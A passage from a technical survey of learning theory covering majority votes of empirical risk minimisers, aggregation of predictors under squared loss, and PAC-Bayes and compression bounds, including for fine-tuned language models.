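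Hanneke's argument doesn't carry over to bagging, because even a modest number of bootstrap samples together cover nearly all the data and leave too little unused. Larsen instead compares bagging with a hypothetical vote among the minimisers from every possible bootstrap sample. If more than two thirds of these minimisers are right on an input, the majority of a few hundred drawn at random will almost certainly be right too. The proof then has to show that the fraction that are right is rarely lower than that.

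Both methods run ERM many times on samples whose size is proportional to m, which is slow if ERM's running time grows quickly with the amount of data. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (Høgsgaard, 2025) gives an algorithm that builds an optimal voter by running ERM repeatedly on at most 550d examples at a time (5,500 for d = 10), however large the full sample is. The algorithm reweights the examples after each run.

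Three is the smallest useful number of voters, since two who disagree have no majority. In *Majority-of-Three*, Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024) proved that a majority vote of three minimisers, each fitted to a separate third of the sample, has an average risk of order d/m. Their guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ had a small extra factor, the logarithm of a logarithm, which they conjectured was unnecessary. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) proved this conjecture in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*. The result holds for every class of finite VC dimension and every rule for breaking ties, as long as the same rule applies to all three thirds.

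### Why three are enough

Let E₁, E₂ and E₃ be the sets of inputs that the three minimisers get wrong. The vote errs only where at least two of them err, so

L(vote) ≤ P(E₁ ∩ E₂) + P(E₁ ∩ E₃) + P(E₂ ∩ E₃).

The remaining step is to show that two of these sets rarely overlap. For an input x, let p(x) be the probability that a minimiser fitted to a random third of the data gets x wrong. Such a minimiser has average risk E[p(x)], where E is the average over inputs. The thirds are independent, so two minimisers both get x wrong with probability p(x)², and their average overlap is E[p(x)²]. An input that one minimiser in a hundred gets wrong counts as 0.01 in the first average but only 0.0001 in the second.

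How many inputs can have a high p(x)? Let G be the set of inputs with p(x) above some level a, and let β be the probability of G. On average, a minimiser gets more than a fraction a of G wrong. But about βm/3 of its training examples lie in G, and it is right on all of those. By the classical bound for ERM, it can't be wrong on much of G unless G contains few examples. Working this out gives

β ≤ C·d·ln(e/a) / (a·m)

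for some constant C, as long as d is at least 1.

If we ignore the slowly changing logarithm in this formula, dividing a by ten allows ten times as many inputs. Inputs with p(x) between 1% and 10% can then add about as much to a single minimiser's risk as those between 10% and 100%, and so can those between 0.1% and 1%. The number of ranges that matter grows like ln(m/d), so the logarithm appears again. In the overlap, each range adds only a tenth as much as the one above it, so the sum stays of order d/m however many ranges there are.

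This covers the average over training samples. To get a guarantee with probability 1 − δ, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy take about ln(1/δ) random test inputs and bound the probability that all of them fall in both error sets. If the overlap between the error sets were large on even a small fraction of training samples, this probability would exceed the bound.

The proof relies on the thirds being separate. Simon had proposed fitting one minimiser to the first third, one to the first two thirds and one to the whole sample, which gives two of the minimisers more data. Aden-Ali and colleagues prove that on some problems this vote does worse than the optimal rate by a factor of order ln ln(m/d). The minimisers' errors are less independent because their training samples overlap.

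### Rates and actual sample sizes

The constants in these theorems are enormous. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's bound is

10⁷·(d + ln(1/δ)) / m.

The known guarantees for d = 10, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 are as follows. The first is an explicit version of the classical bound that Hanneke uses in his proof.

| Learner | Minimisers fitted | Upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Any ERM | 1 | 0.026 |
| Hanneke's vote | 2,187 | 2.9 |
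| Bagging | 233 | constant not given |
| Majority of three | 3 | about 13,000 |

A risk bound above 1 guarantees nothing. Hanneke's bound falls below the one for ERM only when the sample size m exceeds about 10^430, and the bound for the majority of three does so only when m has about two million digits. The constants come from the proofs, and the votes may do far better than their bounds. The theorems establish how the risk shrinks as m grows, but they don't help in choosing a sample size.

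A vote has the better worst case, but it doesn't beat a single minimiser on every problem. Suppose a rule labels a number between 0 and 1 yes if it is below some cutoff, all numbers are equally likely, and ERM returns the largest positive example as the cutoff. With all m examples, ERM has an average risk of about 1/m. With only a third of them, its average risk is about 3/m. A vote among three such minimisers is equivalent to using the middle of their three cutoffs. Since all three cutoffs err on the low side, the vote only reduces the average risk to about 2.5/m, which is still worse than that of one minimiser with all the data.

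### Voters from subsamples and voters from one sample

These voters differ from the near-optimal set of one sample. In the town example, a minimiser fitted to one third of the sample labels some town "yes", and about 96% of the time that town appears in the other two thirds. The minimiser then mislabels those examples, so it is outside the version space of all 5,000 examples. It may still be near-optimal, since it is typically wrong on only three or four of them.

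A vote over the whole version space doesn't have the same guarantee. Suppose the class also contains duplicates of each town's rule, which differ only on inputs that never occur, and each town's rule has more duplicates than the rules for all alphabetically later towns combined. On 5,000 examples, the surviving rules for the first unseen town then outnumber all the others, so the vote labels that town yes. The vote is wrong 85% of the time, exactly like a single minimiser that picks the first unseen town.

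Duplicates have no such effect on a subsample vote, because each subsample contributes one vote however many rules fit it. The theorems about bagging and the majority of three concern minimisers trained on different data, so they don't show that combining all the near-optimal rules from one sample improves on ERM.

### When the best rule makes mistakes

In the agnostic setting, ERM is already optimal up to a constant factor if L* is well above zero, so no vote can improve its rate. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, looked at what happens when L* is small but not zero. They proved that on some problems every proper learner has an excess risk of order

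√( L*·d·ln(1/L*) / m ),

with probability at least 1/16. The best possible rate lacks the factor ln(1/L*) under the root, so proper learners lose a factor of √ln(1/L*). It is about 2.1 when L* is 1% and 2.6 when L* is 0.1%. The result applies when L* is below some constant but above the order of d·ln(m/d)/m.

Their construction again uses a class that leaves out the correct rule. Suppose there are 1,000 possible inputs and the correct label is always yes, but every rule in the class labels exactly ten inputs no. Ten of the inputs are a little rarer than the rest, each appearing about seven times in 10,000 examples instead of ten. The best rule in the class errs only on those ten rare inputs, so its risk is 0.7%.

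To find the best hypothesis, a proper learner would pick the ten inputs that appear least often in the sample. But by chance, about ten of the 990 ordinary inputs appear three times or fewer, and only about one of the rare inputs does. Most of the learner's picks are therefore ordinary inputs, and its risk is close to 1%. As with the thousand guessers, having more candidates makes more extreme results likely by chance, which is where the ln(1/L*) comes from. An improper learner could avoid all errors by always answering yes.

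Hanneke and colleagues found that the ideas behind the votes used in the realisable case don't generalise easily to this setting. Their learner looks for two near-optimal rules that often disagree. Suppose each has a risk of 8% and they disagree on 4% of inputs. Exactly one rule is wrong on each of those inputs, so both are wrong on another 6%. Their error rate on the 96% of inputs where they agree is therefore 6.25%, which makes the remaining problem easier than the original.

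The learner repeats this search on the inputs where all the pairs so far agree. If it finds no pair that disagrees enough, the near-optimal rules are so alike that ordinary ERM does better than we would expect from its general bound. At the end, the learner fits one minimiser to the examples on which every pair agrees and another to the rest, and uses the matching one to predict on each new input. It therefore uses the near-optimal set to divide up the inputs rather than to hold a vote.

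This achieves the optimal rate except when L* is very small. Mathiasen and colleagues' learner achieves it in that case too, by averaging predictors that are not minimisers and are fitted to longer and longer initial parts of the sample.

### Correct examples that spoil a vote

All the results for votes assume independent examples. Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, show that the advantage of votes can disappear if an adversary adds a few more examples, even with correct labels. In their model, the adversary knows the true rule and the distribution. It looks at the m original examples, adds inputs of its choice with their true labels, and shuffles everything together. The learner still has to predict well on new cases from the original distribution.

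ERM keeps its guarantee no matter how many examples the adversary adds. The labels are all correct, so any rule that fits the enlarged sample also fits the m original examples. The original examples are still independent draws, and the classical bound applies to every rule that fits them.

A small version of their construction shows how a vote fails. Suppose there are 2,000 equally likely ordinary inputs, and the true label is always no. The class contains this true rule and, for every group of ten inputs, a rule that labels just those ten yes. Each group also has a marker, an extra input that never occurs naturally and that every rule labels no. If the sample contains a marker but none of the ten inputs in that marker's group, a contrived ERM returns the rule that labels those ten yes. Otherwise it returns the true rule.

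Without an adversary there are no markers, so the vote is always right. A sample of 10,000 examples typically misses about 13 of the 2,000 inputs. The adversary picks ten of these and adds six copies of their marker. After shuffling, there is a more than 99% chance that at least two of the three thirds contain a copy. The minimisers for those thirds label the same ten inputs yes, so the vote does too, which gives it a risk of 0.5%.

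In general, 2m/t added examples, where t is the size of the smallest subsample, are enough to raise a vote's expected risk back to order d·ln(m/d)/m. For Hanneke's vote, bagging and the majority of three, this number stays constant as m grows. With a slightly different class, Larsen and colleagues get the same result for a more natural ERM that picks at random among all the rules that fit. The majority of three can't do much worse than this with so few added examples, because each of its voters keeps the ERM guarantee on its own third and the vote's risk is at most twice their average.

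Another optimal learner, the *one-inclusion graph algorithm*, does much worse when an adversary adds examples after seeing the sample. Instead of using ERM, it considers all the ways the class can label the sample and the new input together, and its expected risk on independent data is at most d/(m + 1). If the adversary adds as many examples as there were originally, the expected risk can be 1/4 even when the VC dimension is 1. The algorithm keeps its original guarantee if the adversary must choose the added examples without seeing the sample. The harm therefore comes from the dependence between the added and original examples, which can also arise when people look at their data before deciding what more to collect.

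Nobody knows whether some other learner can achieve d/m against an adversary who sees the sample. The constructions don't rule it out, because on each of them a simple majority vote over every hypothesis in the class makes no mistakes, even though it ignores the data.

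## When does averaging predictions beat selecting one?

A vote among classifiers can be wrong up to twice as often as its members are on average. When the predictions are numbers and the loss is squared loss, combining them is safer. If predictors f₁, …, f_M have weights w₁, …, w_M that add up to 1, and f_w is their weighted average, then

L(f_w) = Σ w_k L(f_k) − E[ Σ w_k (f_k(x) − f_w(x))² ].

The first term is the risk of drawing one predictor at random with these weights. The second is how much the predictions vary around their average. In *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026) describe this variation as compensating for the weight that inevitably goes to worse predictors.

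### Two rules that nearly tie

Suppose Y is +1 with probability 0.505 and −1 otherwise, so its mean is 0.01. The class contains only two rules, one that always predicts +1 and one that always predicts −1. A wrong prediction has a loss of 4, so their risks are 1.98 and 2.02.

In 10,000 examples, the +1s outnumber the −1s by 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 100. One rule always predicts +1 and the other always predicts −1, and ERM returns the one that predicts the more common label in the sample. It therefore picks the worse rule about 16% of the time, which raises the risk by 0.04. The average of the two rules always predicts 0, which is never exactly right, but its squared error is always 1. Its risk is therefore 1, compared with 1.98 for the better rule.

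This gain comes from the curvature of squared loss. Under absolute loss, a constant prediction p between −1 and 1 has risk 1 − 0.01p, which is linear in p. The two rules then have risks of 0.99 and 1.01, and averaging their predictions gives a risk of 1. This is no better than the mean of their risks, even though absolute loss is convex.

Averaging can still lose to the better rule when the two rules make similar predictions, because there is then little disagreement to pay for the worse one. But similar predictions also make the worse rule easier to detect. Let f and g take values between −1 and 1, let D be the root-mean-square difference between them, and let g have the higher risk by Δ. Their equal average has an excess risk of

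Δ/2 − D²/4.

The difference between the two rules' empirical risks has a standard deviation of at most 4D/√m, so the sample is enough to identify the better rule if Δ is several times larger than that. If Δ is no more than 4D/√m, the average's excess risk is at most 2D/√m − D²/4, which never exceeds 4/m, or 0.0004 for 10,000 examples. Selecting the wrong rule gives an excess risk of Δ, which can be of order 1/√m, as in the example.

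### A thousand candidates

Now let there be M candidate predictors, chosen without using the sample. They might be models that someone trained on other data. Audibert, in *Progressive mixture rules are deviation suboptimal*, proves that any learner that must return one of the candidates can be forced to an average excess risk of order √(ln M/m), while suitable combinations achieve ln M/m. For M = 1,000 and m = 10,000, these orders are 0.026 and 0.0007. With explicit constants, for labels and predictions between −1 and 1, the bounds on the average excess risk in the worst case are:

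| Learner | Bound |
|---|---|
| ERM | at most 0.149 |
| Any learner that selects one candidate | at least 0.015 |
| Progressive mixture (explained below) | at most 0.0055 |
| Any learner at all | at least 0.0003 |

*Learning by mirror averaging* gives a hard case for selection, in which one candidate is slightly better than all the others, which are equally good. This resembles the class of 999 guessers and one good classifier. For example, 999 candidates might predict +1 or −1 by coin toss, while one agrees with the label 51% of the time. Each guesser has a risk of 2, and the better candidate has a risk of 1.96. On 10,000 examples, ERM again selects the better candidate only about 12% of the time, but the equal average of all 1,000 predicts close to 0 everywhere and has a risk of about 1.

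Combining candidates also has limits. Suppose ten inputs each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, and there is a candidate for each of the 1,024 ways of labelling them. A sample of 10,000 typically misses three or four of these inputs, and the learner cannot determine their labels however it weights the candidates.

Audibert's lower bound also applies to penalised ERM and to choosing by cross-validation, since both select a single predictor. It is consistent with the log(N)/m bound for validation mentioned earlier, which limits only the excess over twice the best candidate's risk. Lecué (2007) proves in *Suboptimality of Penalized Empirical Risk Minimization in Classification* that the best achievable rate is either √(ln M/m) or ln M/m, depending on how convex the loss is.

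### Fitting the weights

An obvious way to combine candidates is to run ERM over their *convex hull*, the set of all their weighted averages. This doesn't achieve the rate ln M/m, as Lecué and Mendelson (2008) show in *Aggregation via empirical risk minimization*, answering a question from the statistician Pascal Massart.

In the counterexample, the target function takes the values +1 and −1 as if by coin toss. The candidates are the constant 0, about √m other coin-toss functions unrelated to the target, and the negatives of those functions. The best candidate is 0, and no mixture improves on it. With 100 such functions and 10,000 examples, ERM over the convex hull gives each function a weight of around 0.01 in magnitude, fitted entirely to chance correlations. Together, the weights produce an excess risk of about 0.01, roughly 20 times ln M/m. Selecting a single candidate would almost certainly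 have returned 0, which has no excess risk.

Lecué (2013), in *Empirical risk minimization is optimal for the convex aggregation problem*, proves that ERM over the convex hull of the candidates is optimal, up to a constant, for the harder goal of competing with the best mixture instead of the best single candidate. With M candidates and m examples, the excess risk over the best mixture is of order M/m when M ≤ √m, and √(ln(eM/√m)/m) when M is larger.

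### Keep the near-optimal candidates, then mix

Lecué and Mendelson repair the method by discarding poor candidates first:

1. Split the sample into two halves of n examples each, and find the minimiser f̂ on the first half.
2. Keep every candidate f whose empirical risk on the first half is within C·max(a·D(f), a²) of the minimum. Here D(f) is the root-mean-square difference between f and f̂ on those examples, and a = √((ln M + x)/n).
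3. Run ERM on the second half over all weighted averages of the candidates kept.

The tolerance is larger for candidates whose predictions differ more from those of f̂. A candidate that makes nearly the same predictions as f̂ must have nearly the same empirical risk, because chance can't create a large gap between their risks.

With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−x), the excess risk is at most of order (1 + x)·ln M/m. The proof uses a = √(ln M/m) and D, the largest root-mean-square difference between any two of the candidates kept. Each kept candidate has an excess risk of at most order aD, and the error from fitting weights on the second half has the same bound (when D is very small, the bound is of order a² instead). If D is much larger than a, averaging the best candidate with the one farthest from it gives a gain proportional to D², which outweighs both the excess risk and the fitting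 error. If D is no larger than about a, both are at most of order a², which already gives the ln M/m rate.

Lecué and Mendelson say that their value of C is probably not the best. It is at least 160 when values lie between −1 and 1. With 1,000 candidates and 95% confidence, a tolerance that large can't exclude any candidates until the sample exceeds about 34,000 examples. Below that size, the procedure is the same as ERM over the convex hull of all the candidates, using half the data.

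### The star algorithm

Audibert's method needs no constant, no confidence level and no split. It first finds the minimiser ĝ among the candidates. It then draws a line segment from ĝ to every other candidate, which gives a star shape, and returns the point on the star with the lowest empirical risk. For squared loss, the best point on the segment to g is (1 − λ)ĝ + λg, where

λ = mean[(y − ĝ(x))(g(x) − ĝ(x))] / mean[(g(x) − ĝ(x))²],

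cut off at 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk is at most of order ln(M/δ)/m.

In the two-rule example, the star is the interval from −1 to 1, and the algorithm predicts the sample mean, which is typically between 0 and 0.02. Its risk is almost exactly 1. With the thousand coin-tossing candidates, its risk is about 1.5, which is worse than the equal average because it mixes only two of them. This is still lower than the best candidate's 1.96, and the guarantee covers only the comparison with the best candidate.

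*Pragmatic DML with AI-Learned Representations* (2026) applies the method to a set of prediction pipelines that differ in foundation model or input type.

### Good on average, poor on a bad sample

Exponential weighting averages the candidates with weights proportional to e^(−m·L_S(h)/T), like those in Freund and colleagues' vote. These weights form a Gibbs distribution, and T is called the temperature. Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Aggregation with Exponential Weights is Optimal in Expectation*, prove that if all values lie in an interval of length b and T is at least 4b², the average excess risk is at most T·ln M/(m + 1). Their result settled an open question. A much lower temperature makes the method behave like ERM, and a temperature that grows with m leaves the weights too even.

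However, the average excess risk over samples can be low even when some samples give bad results, because a combination can have a negative excess risk. For the same two rules with b = 2 and T = 16, a rule gets over 99% of the weight once its label leads by 20, which is a small lead in a sample of 10,000. In about 11% of samples, −1 leads by 24 or more, and the excess risk is above 0.03. In about 4% of samples, neither label leads by more than 8, and the prediction beats the better rule by about 0.4 or more. These rare large gains bring the average excess risk down to about −0.03. Someone with only one sample can't rely on such a gain, and a guarantee of order ln(M/δ)/m would allow an excess risk of only about 0.0003 with 89% confidence.

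The *progressive mixture* computes the exponentially weighted predictor on the first 0, 1, 2, …, m examples and averages all m + 1 results. This makes failures rarer but doesn't rule them out. Audibert considers samples in which the wrong label becomes more common early on and stays more common, so nearly all the averaged predictors give more weight to the wrong rule. Such samples are unlikely, but their probability falls only as a power of 1/m. On these samples, the excess risk is of order √(ln m/m), or about 0.03 for 10,000 examples, compared with ln m/m, or about 0.0009, for an optimal method.

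The gap can be even wider in other problems. *Exponential Tail Local Rademacher Complexity Risk Bounds Without the Bernstein Condition* (2022) cites two linear regression estimators whose excess risk is optimal on average but still exceeds a fixed level with a fixed probability.

### When selecting is enough

The lower bound for selection uses a different problem for each sample size, with the best candidate's lead shrinking as m grows. On any one problem with finitely many candidates, the lead is fixed and ERM eventually finds it. For values between 0 and 1, Høgsgaard and colleagues bound the probability that ERM returns a candidate that isn't optimal by

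M·exp(−mΔ²/8),

where Δ is now the gap between the lowest risk and the next lowest. With 1,000 candidates and a gap of 0.1, this is about 0.4% for 10,000 examples and about one in 70 million for 20,000.

Mixing can be a disadvantage when one candidate is clearly better. Suppose Y is 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss, one candidate always predicts 1/2, and the other predicts 0 or 1 according to an irrelevant feature. With m = 100 examples, ERM picks the wrong candidate in fewer than three samples in ten million. The star algorithm mixes in a little of the bad candidate whenever that candidate's predictions happen to match more than half the labels, and its average excess risk is exactly 1/(8m), or 0.00125.

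*Q-aggregation* avoids this. It chooses the weights that minimise half the empirical risk of the weighted average prediction plus half the weighted average of the candidates' empirical risks. The second term penalises putting weight on poor candidates. Lecué and Rigollet studied the method earlier, and its excess risk is of order ln(M/δ)/m at every confidence level. Høgsgaard and colleagues prove that it also matches ERM's exponentially small probability of any excess risk on a fixed problem. They show that no method can always have both properties when there are infinitely many candidates.

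The price of combining also depends on how many candidates are near-optimal. In a bound for Q-aggregation in *Local Risk Bounds for Statistical Aggregation* (2023), the term ln M becomes

ln Σ exp(−c·m·(L(f_j) − L*)),

where c is a constant and the sum is over all candidates. Those whose excess risk is far above 1/m add almost nothing, so a thousand candidates with ten close contenders cost about as much as ten.

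### Large convex classes

If the class contains every average of its members, ERM can return an average without any special procedure. Whether ERM is optimal then depends on how rich the class is. One measure of richness is the number of balls of radius r needed to cover the class, which for many classes grows like exp(r^(−s)) as r shrinks. By a classical result, ERM achieves the best possible rate, m^(−2/(2+s)), when s is below 2. Kur and Rakhlin (2021) explain in *On the Minimal Error of Empirical Risk Minimization* that when s is above 2, ERM's worst-case error can be as large as m^(−1/s).

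The main example is fitting a convex function with bounded slope to noisy data. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is optimal for up to four input variables and suboptimal for five or more. With eight variables and m data points, the best possible error shrinks like m^(−1/3) and ERM's like m^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 8 times as much data for the best method and 16 times for ERM.

Kur and Rakhlin then ask whether ERM does better when the true function is simple. If the error is measured at the sampled inputs, it can't fall below a limit set by how well the whole class can fit noise. With eight variables, this limit is of order m^(−1/2) even if the true function is flat, whereas a method designed for simple functions could reach about 1/m. For 10,000 examples, these are 0.01 and 0.0001, ignoring constant factors. On new inputs, ERM's error can fall below this limit only if the functions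 very close to the truth are about as varied as the whole class. This happens in benign overfitting, where the fitted function can have narrow spikes at the training points and still be accurate elsewhere.

ERM can be rate optimal even over a rich class. *Set structured global empirical risk minimizers are rate optimal in general dimensions* (2019) gives natural examples beyond the classical limit where plain least squares still achieves the optimal rate. Kur and two co-authors also give a short proof of an earlier theorem that, at fixed inputs, no method beats ERM by more than a constant factor on every true function in a convex class.

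They also show that when ERM is suboptimal in such a class, the cause is bias, not variance. The minimiser varies little from sample to sample but is centred on the wrong function. All sufficiently near-optimal functions lie close to that centre, so averaging them leaves the error almost unchanged.

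## What does a probability distribution over hypotheses guarantee?

The exponential weights used earlier to average predictions can also serve as probabilities for drawing a hypothesis at random. The *Gibbs distribution* gives each hypothesis the probability

Q(h) = P(h)·exp(−η·L_S(h)) / Z.

P is the *prior*, a probability distribution over the class. The learner fixes P before seeing the sample, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At η = 0 the learner ignores the data and draws from the prior. Each extra training error multiplies a hypothesis's probability by e^(−η/m), so a larger η penalises errors more heavily. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025) note in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* that the distribution concentrates on the empirical risk minimisers as η goes to infinity.

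A finite η makes the learner more stable. In the earlier choice between "always yes" and "always no", if 51 of 101 labels are yes, changing one label can reverse ERM's decision. With equal prior probabilities and η = 20, the same change only lowers the probability of drawing "always yes" from 55% to 45%.

In general, replacing one example changes each L_S(h) by at most 1/m. Each exp(−η·L_S(h)) then changes by a factor of at most e^(η/m), and so does Z, so no probability changes by a factor of more than e^(2η/m). For 10,000 examples and η = 100, that factor is about 1.02. This kind of limit is called *differential privacy*. It also protects the people in the sample, because the output reveals little about any one of them. In *Adaptive Learning with Robust Generalization Guarantees* (2016), Cummings, Ligett and colleagues study differential privacy as a guarantee of generalisation.

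Stability limits overfitting here as it did for the penalised learner. A bound in *Distribution-Dependent Analysis of Gibbs-ERM Principle* (2019) puts the expected gap between true and training error at η/m or less for the 0–1 loss. The price is a higher training error. With a uniform prior on a finite class, a random draw's average training error can exceed the minimum by up to ln|H|/η. The expected excess risk is therefore at most

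ln|H|/η + η/m.

For the 1,000 rectangles and 10,000 men, the best choice is η ≈ 263, which gives a guarantee of 0.053. ERM's guarantee for the same class was 0.046, so randomising gains nothing in this case. Randomising becomes more useful when the class is too rich for uniform convergence.

### A PAC-Bayes bound

*PAC-Bayes* bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, apply to any distribution Q over hypotheses, including one chosen after seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every Q satisfies

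E_Q[L(h)] ≤ E_Q[L_S(h)] + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m) ).

The left-hand side is the risk of a learner that draws a new hypothesis from Q for each case. The first term on the right is the average training error of such draws. KL(Q‖P), the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over draws from Q. It is zero if Q equals the prior P, and it grows as Q concentrates on hypotheses with low prior probability. The last logarithm increases with the confidence level.

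Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010) prove a slightly different version in their lecture notes *Generalization bounds*. The argument has three steps:

1. Let Δ(h) = L(h) − L_S(h). For a hypothesis fixed in advance, the average of exp(2mΔ(h)²) over samples is at most 2√m. The same limit holds after averaging over P, because P doesn't depend on the sample.
2. By Markov's inequality, the average of exp(2mΔ(h)²) over P is then at most 2√m/δ, except on a share δ of samples.
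3. For any function φ, E_Q[φ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^φ]. Setting φ = 2mΔ² limits the average of Δ² under Q, and the average gap is at most the square root of that.

There is no union bound, so the class can be infinite.

If the learner draws a hypothesis from the prior restricted to a near-optimal set of prior mass p, each member's probability rises by a factor of 1/p, so KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/p). With m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the average gap is at most 0.028 for a set of prior mass 10^(−3), while the gap for a single hypothesis of prior mass 10^(−12) is at most 0.042.

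The bound is therefore tighter when near-optimal hypotheses make up a larger share of the prior. This share is the Rashomon ratio, weighted by the prior. The number of hypotheses and the number of parameters do not appear in the bound. But a larger set also includes hypotheses with more training errors. In this example, the set has the better guarantee only if its average training error is less than 1.5 percentage points above that of the single hypothesis. The Gibbs distribution balances these two effects, since it minimises E_Q[L_S(h)] + KL(Q‖P)/η over all possible Q.

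Keeping many hypotheses does not produce a useful bound when every hypothesis in the class is guessing. The 18 best of the thousand guessers had an average training error of 38% on 100 examples, which gives a bound of 0.60 on their true error. The bound for the best guesser alone is 0.59. Both bounds are above the true error of 0.5, so neither is evidence that these classifiers work.

When training error is zero, a sharper version of the bound applies, and the gap is at most about

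(ln(1/p) + ln(2√m/δ)) / m.

This bound gives 0.0015 for the set and 0.0036 for the single hypothesis. It has the same form as the bound for guess and check, where p was the probability of drawing the true function.

### Draws, priors and tiny volumes

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the average risk under Q, but individual hypotheses can have much higher risk. The guaranteed limit for a majority vote is again twice the limit on the average risk. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) distinguishes these average guarantees from *single-draw* guarantees, which cover one hypothesis that the learner draws once and keeps.

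Maurer (2025) proves a bound for a single draw from the Gibbs distribution in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*. If the exact minimisers have a prior mass of 10^(−3), the limit of 0.028 also holds for a single draw at any η, with 95% probability over the sample and the draw together. The bound doesn't cover a minimiser that another program picks from the set. With a continuous prior, any single point has a prior mass of zero, so KL(Q‖P) is infinite for a learner that always returns that point.

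The guarantee also depends on the prior, just as the Rashomon ratio depends on how we weight the hypotheses. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that uninformative priors can make bounds for language-model prompts useless, especially with few examples, and uses more informative priors to tighten the bounds.

This dependence matters in a dispute about "flat minima", wide regions of weight space with low training loss. Many researchers believe that networks in these regions generalise well. Critics reply that rescaling a network's weights can make a wide minimum narrow without changing the function the network computes. Maurer answers that the prior must be rescaled in the same way, which leaves the prior mass around each minimum unchanged. That is right, but it means that a minimum is wide only relative to a chosen prior.

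The volume may also be too small to estimate by random draws, as some Rashomon ratios are. For 10,000 handwritten digits, Maurer estimates that a prior mass of e^(−100), or about 4 × 10^(−44), is consistent with a gap of about 1%.

### How tight are the bounds for neural networks?

A bound on an error rate is *vacuous* if it holds for any classifier, such as an error of at most 100%. Uniform convergence usually gives only vacuous bounds for large networks. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples by training a distribution over the weights to make the bound itself small.

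Maurer and colleagues wanted bounds for a more standard training method, gradient descent with added noise, which approximately draws from a Gibbs distribution. They used an identity from physics: if the training error at the final η is zero, KL(Q‖P) equals the area under the curve of average training error as η rises from 0 to its final value. On easy data the error drops while η is still small, so the area is small. With 8,000 handwritten digits in two classes, the average training error fell from 0.5 to 0.17 by η = 500. With shuffled labels, the network eventually reached a training error of about 0.1, but the error fell so slowly as η rose that the bound stayed above 0.5.

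On the full ten-class digit task, their bounds were 0.247 for a fully connected network with a test error of 0.034, and 0.203 for a convolutional one with a test error of 0.018. The best earlier bounds in their comparison were 0.316 and 0.217, for networks that made more test errors. But the new figures are not strict guarantees. The noisy training only approximates the Gibbs distribution, so Maurer and colleagues rescaled the KL term until the bound for shuffled labels was no lower than the known error, then assumed that the same factor was right for the real labels.

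Recent work on language models relies on compression. The prior assigns a probability of roughly 2^(−b) to a hypothesis that takes b bits to write down, so KL(Q‖P) is about 0.69b when Q puts all its probability on that hypothesis. Writing down all the weights would take far too many bits. But if the original model is fixed in advance and had no access to the sample, only the bits needed to describe the changes made in fine-tuning count.

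*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) applies this to models that judge whether another model's response is safe. Its most compact fine-tuning adjusts a model of eight billion parameters through 32 numbers, one per layer, each rounded to one of three values. These numbers and a shared scale take 80 bits to encode. Encoding the length of this description as well brings KL(Q‖P) to about 63 nats. The resulting bound on the true error exceeds the training error by at most 0.21 with 792 examples, and by at most 0.011 with 300,000.

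On the largest dataset, which has about 300,000 examples, the bounds on the error rate ranged from 0.169 to 0.226 across five models. LoRA, a standard method that fine-tunes a model by adding small matrices to its weights, took between 0.8 and 28 million bits there, and its bound was 1. The compact models had tighter bounds than LoRA, but their test errors were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher.

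Holding back data for validation would give a tighter guarantee on a dataset of this size. With 30,000 validation examples, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap to 0.007 for any fixed model, however many bits it takes to describe. The compression bound is more attractive when labels are scarce, since all the examples can be used for training. It also helps explain why the model generalises.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) obtained similar results in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, for a four-billion-parameter model trained on tasks such as mathematics and programming. They first trained a version with many adjustable numbers, then taught a very compact version to imitate it. Only the compact version counts towards the bound, because PAC-Bayes bounds don't depend on how the learner found its hypothesis. The guaranteed accuracy was within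 6 to 11 percentage points of the compact model's measured accuracy, and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. Compression reduced accuracy by 3% to 16% relative to the larger version.

Both sets of guarantees hold only for new cases from the same distribution as the training data. Both also apply to one fixed model, so they are not evidence that a random draw or an average would do better. They resemble volume arguments in that coarse rounding works only if many nearby settings of the weights do about equally well.

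### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* describes how fast the near-optimal volume shrinks as the tolerance gets tighter. It concerns models that assign probabilities to data, under log loss. Suppose a model has d parameters and some setting of them gives the true distribution. Let V(ε) be the prior mass of all settings with excess risk at most ε. As Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) explain in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, for small ε

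V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(ln(1/ε))^(k−1).

The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*, and k, a whole number, is its *multiplicity*. A *regular* model has one best setting, and the risk curves upwards from it in every direction. The near-optimal settings then fill an ellipsoid whose width is proportional to √ε, so V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. In a *singular* model, such as a neural network, the risk stays flat along some directions because different weights compute the same function. The learning coefficient is then at most d/2 (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI safety*) and can be much smaller.

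Levine uses a small singular model with excess risk a²b², where a and b lie between −1 and 1. One way to get it is to let y equal a·b·x plus normal noise of variance 1/2, with x either +1 or −1, and to suppose that y is in fact pure noise. Every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is then exactly right, so the best settings form a cross instead of a point. With a uniform prior, the share of settings with |ab| ≤ √ε is

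V(ε) = √ε·(1 + ½ln(1/ε)).

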